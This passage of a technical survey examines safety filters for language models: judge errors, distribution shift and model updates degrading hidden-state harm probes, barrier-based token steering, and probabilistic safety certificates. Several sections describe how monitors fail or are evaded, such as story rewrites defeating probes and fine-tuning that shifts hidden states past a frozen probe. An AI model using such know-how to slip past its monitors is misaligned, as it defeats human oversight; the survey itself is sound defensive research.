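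Judges also err in different directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. Fanar's ratio of missed violations to false alarms was about 20 to 1 under one prompt and about 5 to 1 when the prompt contained examples. Another judge in the same test raised false alarms more often than it missed violations. Replacing the judge that labels the training data could therefore move the boundary of the safe set in either direction.

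*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited four judges, including the HarmBench classifier on which BarrierSteer depends. The study collected 6,642 human labels for answers to adversarial prompts. A fifth judge had already marked all of these answers as harmful, but people rated 78% of them harmless. On average, the four judges did only slightly better than chance. Selecting answers this way probably made the task unusually hard, and the study provides little evidence about harmful answers that the fifth judge had marked as harmless. But the results show that attack success rates can be much too high because judges mistake harmless answers for harmful ones.

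Some of the evidence on judges is also more favorable. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority verdict of five language models matched that of three people on 92.2% of 500 answers. The people's agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so much of the remaining disagreement may come from answers that are ambiguous to people too. But majority voting doesn't remove errors that judges share. Wang and Song found that all four of their models were wrong about the same text 9.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Most of these cases were abuse of individuals, which the models counted as hate speech but which falls outside HateCheck's definition, so the shared errors partly reflect different definitions.

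Even human labels may measure something other than harm. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply with a harmful request, even if its instructions would not work. This is a reasonable test of whether a model resists attacks, but useless instructions for a weapon pose less danger than working ones.

### Hard cases

The judge in *SARSteer* raised 43 false alarms, all on answers in which the model refused a request and then explained why it was dangerous, how to prevent the harm or what to do instead. The judge apparently reacted to the topic. If such verdicts are used as training labels, the barrier learns to steer away from some of the best available answers. Quotations are also difficult for a token filter. Text that condemns abuse often has to quote it, and the abusive words may come before the sentence that condemns them.

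Judges make the opposite error on polite text with dangerous content. The 26 answers that the judge missed in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* contained subtle harm, and the judges in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* missed harmful content presented as information. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

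The harm in a medical answer may depend on facts that are not in the text. A dose that is right for an adult can be dangerous for a small child. If a parent asks about a dose without mentioning the child's age, the conversation can be identical to one about an adult, and any classifier has to give both the same score. The designer can only block the answer in both cases or allow it in both. Having the model ask for the patient's age would help, but a better classifier would not.

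In other cases, answers that are harmless on their own cause harm when combined. Suppose a stalker asks in one conversation which gym appears in the background of a photo, and in another when that gym's car park is usually empty. Both answers may be harmless for almost everyone who asks. A classifier that reads the whole text could notice the combination if both questions came up in one conversation. But here no single state contains both answers, so each conversation can stay inside its safe set while the stalker gets what he needs. The designer could extend the state to cover everything a user has ever asked, but the stalker could still use a second account or another company's model. Tran and colleagues leave even ordinary multi-turn conversations to future work.

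### What a measured reduction supports

Defenders of these methods can reply that an imperfect safe set is still useful. Tran and colleagues say they aim to steer answers towards an approximate safe set, not to prove that every text is safe. They cite recent evidence that hidden-state classifiers work well enough for production systems, and their own results, such as the drop in harmful answers from 22.77% to 0.86% in the test with 14 categories.

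Errors by the judge could change the size of this reduction without eliminating it. As an invented example, suppose 250 of 1,000 unsteered answers are harmful and the judge flags 228 of them, giving a measured rate of 22.8%. Because the barrier was learned from the same judge, steering may remove only the kinds of harm that the judge flags. If 9 of the flagged answers remain, along with the 22 that the judge missed, the measured rate is 0.9% but the true rate is 3.1%, more than three times as high. Harm would have fallen by a factor of 8 instead of 25, which is still a large improvement.

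If some of the 228 answers were false alarms, the model was safer to begin with than the measured rate suggests, and steering changed some answers that needed no correction. To find out how much harm the method prevents, people would have to label samples of both steered and unsteered answers, including those the judge passed.

The defenders' reply therefore supports a claim about how often harm occurs in a tested set of prompts. A guarantee about the text would have to cover every answer, so a single harmful answer with an acceptable score would refute it. One version of the BarrierSteer paper describes its theorem as providing "safety guarantees for LLM", although its limitations section restricts the guarantees to hidden representations. Another version states in its appendix that the method does not provide a worst-case safety guarantee.

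## Unseen contexts and distribution shift

A classifier learns the harm score s from a sample, and the invariance proofs don't guarantee that s tracks harm outside that sample. Suppose a toxicity classifier has learned only from English comments and gives every Swahili text a score of about 0.2. With τ = 0.9, an abusive answer in Swahili has b of about 0.7 at every token. The theorem still holds, but the filter never intervenes because the answer always satisfies the barrier condition.

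Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Users may raise topics or write in languages that the training data lacked. Harm may take a form that nobody had labelled, and a context may be much longer than any training example. The developer may update the language model, so that the same text produces different hidden states. Someone may search for prompts on which the score is wrong. The filter itself also causes a shift, because it selects which texts the model goes on to produce.

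### Each prompt has its own distribution

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, gave an early account of this problem for filters that score whole answers. Each prompt produces its own distribution of answers, but the classifier was trained on a different one, such as comments on a news site. The researchers assume that whether a text is toxic depends only on the text, so the correct labels stay the same. The classifier can still fail if it relies on a pattern specific to its training data. For example, if abusive posts on a forum tend to contain grammatical mistakes, a classifier trained on those posts can learn to treat mistakes as a sign of toxicity. It can then miss abuse that a language model writes in correct grammar.

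They tested this example with classifiers based on BERT, a small language model. They had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, insert mistakes into the toxic training comments and the harmless test comments. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to make the misleading pattern more informative. After ordinary training, the classifier classified only 6% of the test comments correctly.

A more realistic test used GPT-3's answers to two sets of 200 prompts. People labelled a sample of the answers. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it flags with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.54 for prompts taken from web pages. It was only 0.16 for prompts from a template about what a member of some profession said in a heated conversation. The prompts in this second set differed by only a few words, yet the classifier's loss varied widely between them.

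Zheng and colleagues proposed invariant learning as a remedy. It divides the training data into "environments" in which the misleading patterns differ in strength, and penalises the classifier for behaving differently across them. In the grammar test, the strongest penalty raised accuracy from 6% to 16%. On the answers from GPT-3, none of three methods clearly helped when the researchers chose the penalty's strength from training data alone. When they used labelled answers from the new prompts instead, one method cut the loss on the template prompts by about a third, though the F1 score stayed below 0.2. Zheng and colleagues describe generalising to any distribution of text as an open problem.

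### How far the error can rise

If the correct labels stay the same, the total variation distance limits how much a shift can increase a classifier's error. For two distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of texts:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no texts in common. Let E be the set of texts that the classifier gets wrong. Its error is P(E) on the old data and Q(E) on the new data. Since E is one of the sets in the maximum,

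Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q).

With an error of 1% on the old data and a distance of 0.2, the error on the new data is at most 21%, and it can be that high. Suppose the classifier gets 10 of 1,000 old texts wrong, and texts of a new kind then replace 200 of the texts it got right. It makes 210 errors if it gets all the new texts wrong and 10 if it gets them all right, but the bound is 21% in both cases.

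The bound also fails if the definition of harm changes. If a company starts to count unlicensed financial advice as harmful, E changes but the texts do not, so the distance is 0 even though the error may rise sharply.

The distance is rarely known in practice, because almost every long text is unique and two samples will share hardly any texts even if they come from the same source. A designer can find a lower bound on the distance by training a second classifier to tell the two sources apart. If it recognises a share r₁ of the texts from the first source and r₂ from the second, the distance is at least r₁ + r₂ − 1. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. If it recognises prompts from each of two datasets at that rate, the datasets are at least 0.93 apart, so a harm classifier with 1% error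 on one has an error ceiling of at least 94% on the other. A useful guarantee would need an upper bound on the distance, which these tests do not provide.

### New topics and new kinds of harm

Most of the evidence on new data comes from classifiers that score prompts. These classifiers use hidden states in much the same way as those in barrier filters, but barrier filters must score unfinished answers, which is harder.

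Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of seven models. They were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training. On new datasets, they flagged between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests but kept their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When the researchers also rephrased the requests, the classifiers accepted 83% to 100% of them. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The researchers conclude that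 the classifiers had mainly learned the phrasing of instructions and certain trigger words.

The low detection rates on new datasets depend on a fixed threshold, so a different threshold might raise some of them. Fomin's main measure, the AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Fomin trained linear classifiers on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC over all the left-out data was 0.912, compared with 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Because Fomin pooled the predictions for all the datasets, the AUC also falls when scores shift between them. So no single threshold for all the datasets would fully restore the earlier performance.

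Results for particular kinds of harm are hard to predict. When Fomin left out a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of them, while the one for Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

Guard models, which are separate classifiers that read the text, also work unevenly across kinds of harm. Fomin compared two of them with the linear classifier for Llama-3.1-8B, which had not trained on the dataset under test:

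| Kind of prompt | Flagged by PromptGuard 2 | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 69.7% |
| Attempts to talk the model out of its safety training | 48.5% | 28.9% | 71.2% |
| Instructions hidden in data the model reads | 37.3% | 27.4% | 66.7% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100.0% | 15.2% | 79.2% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% |

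The linear classifier's lead over Llama Guard in the second and third rows comes partly from raising more false alarms. At a stricter threshold, where the classifier flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, it still detected 59.5% and 53.1% of the harmful requests in those rows. Llama Guard detected almost all the harmful requests of the kind it was built for, but missed more than 70% of each other kind. The safe set of a barrier based on such a score would therefore contain most of the other attacks.

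### Longer contexts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes small classifiers that use the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of these classifiers on short prompts, then tested them on long prompts that placed a request before, after or between large collections of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

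| How the classifier combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest values anywhere in the prompt | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average with learned weights, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

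Averaging the tokens' harm scores fails because the rest of the prompt dilutes the harmful request. Fifty harmful tokens among 900,000 carry 1/18,000 of the weight in the average. Taking the highest score avoids dilution but lets any single harmless token raise a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% for a prompt of 10,000 tokens and about 59% for one of 900,000.

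Averaging over short windows solved most of this problem without long training examples. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither method solved harmful requests that build up over several turns, and the window method missed 26% of them.

Safety Polytope and BarrierSteer test the state at each token separately, so dilution by averaging doesn't affect them directly. A longer answer gives them more chances to intervene by mistake, which is closer to the problem in the third row of the table. Attention also mixes the whole context into the state they test, so a long document in the prompt can produce states unlike those from the short prompts in their training data.

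### When the language model changes

Developers regularly replace a language model with a newer version. If they keep the same classifier and threshold, the classifier then scores hidden states from a different network. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested the effect of 16 public model updates on classifiers whose thresholds had been set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 10 of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half.

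The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when an instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B replaced the original, yet the AUC fell by only 0.0058. This can happen because the AUC measures only the order of the scores. If an update adds 0.2 to every score, harmful texts still score higher than harmless ones as often as before, but b falls by 0.2 everywhere and many harmless texts leave the safe set.

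In all 10 tests with many more false alarms, the classifier also detected more harmful prompts, so the main harm was reduced usefulness. The remaining case was more dangerous because detection of harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5% after Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2. The AUC again barely moved, from 0.978 to 0.973, so a designer who monitored only the AUC would have missed the drop in detection.

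*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) also found that an old classifier still ranks texts well after a model is updated. In four model families, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors. Yet the old classifier's AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts. A linear classifier's score depends only on a prompt's position along the classifier's own direction, so safe and unsafe prompts can stay separated even after a considerable rotation.

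Steering may be more sensitive to rotation than detection is. If the direction that lowers harm rotates by 35 degrees and the filter keeps pushing along the old one, a push of length 1 moves the state 0.82 along the new direction and 0.57 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular movement could affect the answer in other ways. Tsatsos tested only detection, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Simulated updates can look much worse than these real ones. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) perturbs the vectors that a toxicity classifier takes as input with random noise, a fixed displacement or a rotation. According to Shire and Kim's summary, the AUC fell to chance level while the classifier's confidence stayed high. Real updates preserve more of the ranking, probably because the new model starts from the old model's weights.

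### Prompts chosen to defeat the score

The total variation bound helps little against an attacker, who can choose the new distribution. An attacker who finds one text in E can send it every time, making the error rate on their prompts 100%, however rare such texts are in ordinary use.

Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite cyberattack requests as stories, and used an automatic judge to check that the answers were still harmful. Their window classifier missed 42% of these prompts, compared with 9% of the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 21%, so the problem is not limited to small classifiers. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. BarrierSteer had the same weakness on Gemma.

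### The shift that the filter causes

Even without an attacker, filtering changes which texts users see. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely answers, of which 990 are harmful. The classifier catches 970 of these, or 98%, and accepts all 10 harmless ones. If the system refuses whenever an answer fails, 2% of the users who send this prompt see a harmful answer. If it instead tries again until an answer passes, every user gets one of the 30 accepted answers, 20 of which are harmful, so 67% of users see a harmful answer with the same classifier.

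A token filter makes a similar selection each time it removes tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If most natural continuations fail the filter, their probability goes to the few that pass, including harmful ones the classifier has missed.

Selection favors classifier errors more strongly when a system looks for the best score instead of accepting anything below the threshold. Suppose one candidate in 100 is a harmful text that the classifier mistakenly gives the lowest harm score of all. A random choice produces such a text 1% of the time, but choosing the lowest-scoring of 30 candidates produces one about 26% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰). Karnik and Bansal's method is exposed to this effect because it tries random changes to a hidden state and keeps the one with the best estimate. The strings of cheerful hashtags from Miyaoka and Inoue's strictest filter are probably a harmless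 example.

Correcting hidden states causes a more extreme shift, because linear control moves an unsafe state exactly onto a plane where practically none of the model's natural states lie. The total variation distance between corrected and natural states is therefore close to 1, and a low error on natural states puts no useful limit on the error for corrected ones. Evidence that corrected states are safe has to come from the text the model writes after the correction.

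Optimizing strongly against a fixed score can defeat it, though the direct evidence for this comes from training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning a model against a frozen linear classifier shifted the model's hidden states until the classifier failed to detect them. When the researchers kept updating the classifier, its direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees. A filter acts on one answer at a time and doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect is probably weaker, but how much weaker is unknown.

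### Broader training and certificates

Training on more varied data can help, but variety alone does not remove false patterns. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues found that good performance across their tests required both varied training data and a suitable way of combining token scores. Fomin trained classifiers on more than a dozen datasets, and they still lost accuracy on new ones. Fomin also tried seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their data sources. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7, far smaller than the drop on new data.

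One of these techniques removed the directions in the hidden states that best identified the dataset. This made detection worse overall, apparently because the same directions also carry information about harm. The choice of training examples may matter more than their number. Tsatsos trained classifiers on XSTest, in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, and these classifiers beat a text-only one by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On the second set of prompts, their advantage was 0.03 to 0.20 AUC, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

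A method that takes less compute, from *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), appends an instruction to classify the user's message, scores the hidden state at the end of the instruction, and removes the instruction before the model answers. This raised a model's average AUC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points, and it helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking the model to sort messages into classes called "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking it to sort them into malicious and benign. The instruction has 29 tokens, which adds little compute to a single check of the prompt, but a barrier filter that used it at every step would have to process 29 extra tokens for each token of the answer.

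Another approach is to prove that the classifier withstands certain changes to its input. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, do this for word substitutions in a toxicity detector. They first train the embeddings so that words with similar meanings, including toxic ones, lie close together. For a given sentence, they then let every word's embedding move by up to a radius r in each coordinate and compute a region guaranteed to contain all the resulting network outputs. If every output in the region gives the same verdict, no change within r can alter it. A search finds the largest such r. If all the listed substitutes for the sentence's words lie within that radius, the sentence is certified against every combination of them, with no need to test each combination.

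The detector was 95% accurate, and half of the test sentences received a certificate. A sentence without one is not necessarily vulnerable, because the calculated region may include outputs that no substitution can produce. The certificate shows only that the detector's verdict stays the same under the listed substitutions, so a sentence that the detector wrongly accepts can also receive one. It does not cover new topics, longer contexts or free paraphrases.

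Scaling up the method may be difficult. The toxicity detector had only three transformer blocks. In a related salary-prediction task, the method certified 90% of sentences for a model with eight blocks but 12% for one with ten, although both models were 88% accurate. The classifiers that score hidden states take their input from a layer of a much larger network, and a certificate for them would have to cover every layer below it.

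### Detecting a shift and refitting the score

If a system could detect unfamiliar inputs, it could treat them as unsafe. The designer would add a second barrier that is negative on unfamiliar states, so the safe set would contain only familiar states with low harm scores. The invariance theorem would apply to this smaller set under the same premises. However, harmless questions on new topics would fall outside the set, so the system would withhold or distort many answers that people want.

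Uncertainty in the harm score is an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar prompts. Kramár and colleagues send a prompt to a full language model when the small classifier's score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. This helps with an unfamiliar prompt only if its score falls in the uncertain range, so the Swahili answer with a steady score of 0.2 would never reach the second classifier.

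Shire and Kim's results favour checking the threshold directly after a model update. They passed stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimated how many the old threshold would now flag. This check identified 91.8% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. A general test for any change in the scores identified 96.6% of the damaging cases but cleared only 54.3% of the others. A rule based on the AUC identified just 1.9% of the damaging cases. None of these checks would detect a new topic in users' messages, because the stored prompts stay the same.

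The designer can then choose a new threshold from the scores of the stored prompts, without new labels. In the nine tests for which Shire and Kim report the result, this brought the rate of false alarms back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But after the Mistral update with the largest increase in false alarms, the classifier with the new threshold detected only 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

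When a classifier's harm scores no longer rank harmful text above harmless text as reliably, the designer has to retrain the classifier. The designer can reuse old labels for prompts, because a harmful request is still harmful when it is sent to a new model. Barriers like those in BarrierSteer are trained on a model's own answers, so the designer has to generate new answers and have them judged. New kinds of harm also need new labels, and someone has to notice the harm first.

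A new score or threshold defines a new barrier function. If the system switches to it halfway through an answer, a text with b = 0.3 under the old function may have b = −0.1 under the new one. The induction behind the guarantee then no longer applies, because it assumes that the text starts inside the safe set. To keep the guarantee, the system has to either finish the answer with the old function or confirm that the current text is inside the new safe set before switching.

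## Guarantees stated as probabilities

The invariance theorems guarantee that the harm score never passes the threshold. A weaker guarantee is that an answer is harmful with probability at most p. A designer can sometimes establish this by testing the model, without equations for its dynamics or a proof that every state has a safe intervention. People can label the test answers, so the guarantee can apply to harm itself instead of a learned score. However, it allows some harmful answers. At p = 1%, a system that gives a million answers a day may produce 10,000 harmful ones, and the guarantee does not identify which ones they are.

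The meaning of p also depends on whether the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens, the users' choice of prompts or the designer's sample of test data. This matters most when there is an attacker, who does not choose prompts at random.

### How small risks add up

Miyaoka and Inoue suggested relaxing their token filter's condition so that it holds only with a chosen probability. If each token then has a 0.1% chance of taking the text out of the safe set, the chance of at least one failure over 500 tokens is at most 500 × 0.001 = 50%. This is because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related (the union bound).

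If each token has a 0.1% chance of failure and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 500 tokens is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Even without independence, this figure is an upper limit if the risk at each token is at most 0.1% after every safe text. If failures always occur together, for example because one prompt in 1,000 defeats the filter at every token, the total risk is 0.1%.

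Under the union bound, limiting the risk over 500 tokens to 1% requires a risk of at most 0.002% per token. Exact invariance avoids this problem because the risk at each token is zero, so the total is also zero. Most probabilistic methods avoid it by bounding the risk of a whole answer directly.

### Testing one prompt many times

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a given model, with fixed sampling settings, gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. An oracle labels each answer as harmful or harmless. It can be a list of forbidden words, a classifier or a human moderator.

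Their first method is the Clopper–Pearson bound from 1934. Suppose the model answers the same prompt 300 times and none of the answers is harmful. If the true risk is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A one-sided 95% bound is the value of p at which the result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If none of 300 answers is harmful, the designer can claim a risk of at most about 1%. If one is harmful, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Showing that the risk is below one in a million requires about three million answers with no harmful ones.

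The 95% refers to the sampling. If many designers repeated the test, at least 95% of them would obtain a bound no lower than the true risk. (Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which also bounds the risk from below and splits the permitted 5% error between the two sides. Its upper limit for 300 harmless answers is about 1.2%.)

The bound holds only if the answers are independent and the system does not change. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, so a certificate for one temperature does not apply to another.

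A different prompt also needs a new test. A designer who wants bounds for 1,000 prompts that all hold with 95% confidence can use the union bound and allow each bound a 0.005% chance of being wrong. This takes about 990 harmless answers per prompt instead of 300. An attacker can still choose from far more prompts than anyone can test, and the certificates for the tested prompts, though still valid, do not cover the untested ones.

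The same correction is necessary when a designer tests several systems and keeps the best. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies it to candidate instructions for a language model that screens inputs, and bounds the share of attacks that the model misses with each candidate. With 20 candidates, the bound for one that misses none of 300 attacks is 2.0% instead of 1.0%, because each candidate gets only a twentieth of the permitted probability of error.

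### Searching for rare harm

Sampling rarely finds harm that occurs once in a million answers, and if no sample is harmful, the lower bound on the probability of harm is zero. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search the tree of possible answers, in which each branch is a token with a known probability. The probability of an answer's opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities. When the oracle flags an opening, the search adds that opening's probability to a running total and stops exploring the branch.

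To guide the search, Nazeri and colleagues take 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, average the hidden states of each group, and use the difference as a "harmful" direction. The search prioritizes probable openings whose hidden states point in this direction. If the direction is wrong, the search finds less harm, but the total is still a valid lower bound because it includes only the probabilities of openings that the oracle flagged. This bound has no sampling error, unlike the Clopper–Pearson bound.

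For each request below, both methods could generate up to 1,000 tokens per setting. The ranges cover several temperatures, with each token chosen from the model's 10 or 20 most likely tokens.

| Request | Model | Upper bound from sampling | Highest lower bound from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 25–28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 4–5% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
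| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 9–12% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The upper bounds are high because 1,000 tokens yield few complete answers. A bound of 26.4%, the most common value for Phi-4, corresponds to 12 harmless samples. In the second row, the true risk could be anywhere from less than one in a million to about one in twenty.

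The search can prove that a model sometimes causes harm, but it cannot certify that harm is rare. Certifying this would require finding harmless answers whose probabilities add up to nearly 1, which is impractical because there are too many possible answers.

For the first three requests, the oracle classified an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed words or phrases. One flagged answer to the Wi-Fi request warned that such hacking is illegal and then named a common package for network tasks. The lower bound is exact for the probability that an answer contains a listed word or phrase, which only approximates the probability of harm.

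The calculation also assumes that an answer stays harmful once the oracle flags it. This holds for a word list, but a classifier may flag a partial answer that quotes an insult and then accept the complete answer because it condemns the insult. The total could then exceed the probability that the complete answer is harmful.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare harm. It draws answers from an unsafe version of the model, which produces harm often, and corrects for the difference in probability between the two versions. If an answer has a probability of 10% under the unsafe version and one in ten million under the real model, each occurrence counts as a millionth of an answer. This takes far fewer samples than sampling the real model directly, but Nazeri and colleagues note that the estimate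 has no formal guarantee. For example, the unsafe version might almost never write some harmful answer that the real model gives more often.

### Calibrated streaming guardrails

A designer can cover varied prompts by calibrating a system on a sample of them. Suppose the designer has harm scores for the answers to 99 prompts, and a new prompt arrives. The 100 prompts are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as when all are drawn independently from the same source. The new answer's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it is higher than all the others is at most 1%. This argument is the basis of conformal prediction and holds for any language model and any score.

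*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a related method to bound the average risk of a system that corrects its answers while writing them. After each claim, which is roughly a sentence, a guardrail model reads the text. The system compares the guardrail's probability for "safe" with its highest probability for any category of harm. If the difference is at or below a chosen margin, the system deletes the claim and samples a new one. With a margin of 0.5, it keeps a claim rated 0.8 safe and 0.15 violent but deletes one rated 0.6 safe and 0.3 violent. If the system makes no progress for too long, it perturbs the language model's stored vectors to get more varied claims.

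Kang and colleagues run this system on a set of calibration prompts and average the guardrail's probability that each answer is unsafe. They then add an allowance for sampling error, using the smaller of two standard bounds. If the average over 1,000 prompts is 2%, the certified risk at 95% confidence is about 3.1%.

The theorem applies this limit to the risk of each new answer, but the proof only supports a limit on the average risk. Suppose 10% of answers have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. Calibration on 1,000 prompts would typically give a limit of about 12%. The average risk of 10% is below this limit, but one answer in ten exceeds it, and the theorem as written allows only one in twenty to do so. The confidence level refers to the choice of calibration set, and the average is taken over both the prompts and the model's random choices.

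Another theorem incorrectly states that deleting and resampling individual claims gives the same distribution as discarding whole answers until one passes. Discarding whole answers makes an opening rarer if few of its continuations pass, while resampling only the latest claim does not. A token filter distorts the distribution over whole texts for the same reason. The error does not affect the risk certificate, because the certificate comes from measuring the system's actual answers.

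Kang and colleagues tested the method on two Llama models with harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. They added strings of characters that an automated search had optimised to make each model comply. The method had the lowest average risk of the six they compared, and the measured risks were close to the certified limits. With a target of 10%, every certified configuration had a measured risk below 10%. Generation took about 7 seconds per answer, or less than 5 when the system stored the guardrail's earlier computations. Choosing the safest of ten complete answers took more than 40 seconds.

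The same guardrail model corrected the answers and scored their risk, so the certificate does not count harm that the model misses. The certificate also holds only if later prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. If the calibration set includes known attacks, the certificate covers attackers who keep using them in the same proportion. An attacker who searches for prompts that defeat the guardrail violates this condition, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks and new kinds of queries may compromise safety.

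The total variation bound still limits how much the average risk can rise. If a new attack that always succeeds replaces 1% of the prompts, a certified risk of 3% rises to at most 4%, even though every user of the new attack gets a harmful answer.

The developer must also keep the system unchanged after certification. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives a related certificate that requires the model's weights, the sampling procedure, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts to stay the same between certification and use. A change that alters the certified distribution requires a new certificate.

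### A bound for every prompt

Domain certification removes the dependence on prompts by checking answers against a model that is not given the prompt. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider a company that wants its chatbot to stay on one topic, such as health. They combine a capable general model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text about that topic.

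L writes a complete answer y to the prompt x. The system accepts the answer if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·G(y),

where N is the number of tokens in y and k sets how strict the test is. Otherwise, it tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer. Off-topic text tends to fail because G gives it a very low probability.

The test also limits how often any particular answer can appear. If L is more likely to write y than the right-hand side allows, the system rejects y every time. If not, each attempt produces y with a probability of at most 2^(kN)·G(y). Over T attempts, the union bound gives

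probability of y ≤ T·2^(kN)·G(y), for every prompt x.

Suppose k = 5, T = 1 and an answer has ten tokens. If G assigns an off-topic answer a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, no prompt can make the system return it with a probability above 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. If G assigns a medical answer a probability of 2⁻³⁰, the bound is 2²⁰, which provides no restriction because it is greater than 1.

An adversarial prompt therefore does not invalidate the premise. An instruction to repeat a forbidden sentence raises L(y|x), which makes the system reject the sentence. To succeed, the attacker has to keep L(y|x) low enough to pass the test, which also makes the sentence a rare output.

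In the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B, and G had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 question–answer pairs. When Emde and colleagues set k so that the system rejected 10% of genuine medical answers, 95% of the off-topic answers had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. Tests with Shakespeare's plays and computer science news gave similar results. But short, ambiguous answers are harder to exclude. The medical analysis left out off-topic answers that could also have been medical, such as "10 million people every year", and concentrated on answers of at least ten tokens.

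Tighter bounds make the system less useful. On PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, the unprotected model scored 73.4%. When every off-topic answer in the test set was limited to a probability of at most 10⁻⁵, the score fell to 66.7%, and at 10⁻¹⁰ it fell to 47.7%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose correctly and the system accepted the reference answer in full.

These bounds apply to single answers, but an unwanted topic can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Even without protection, a particular 100-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ if each token has a probability of one half. A tiny bound on each wording therefore does not show that answers on that topic are rare.

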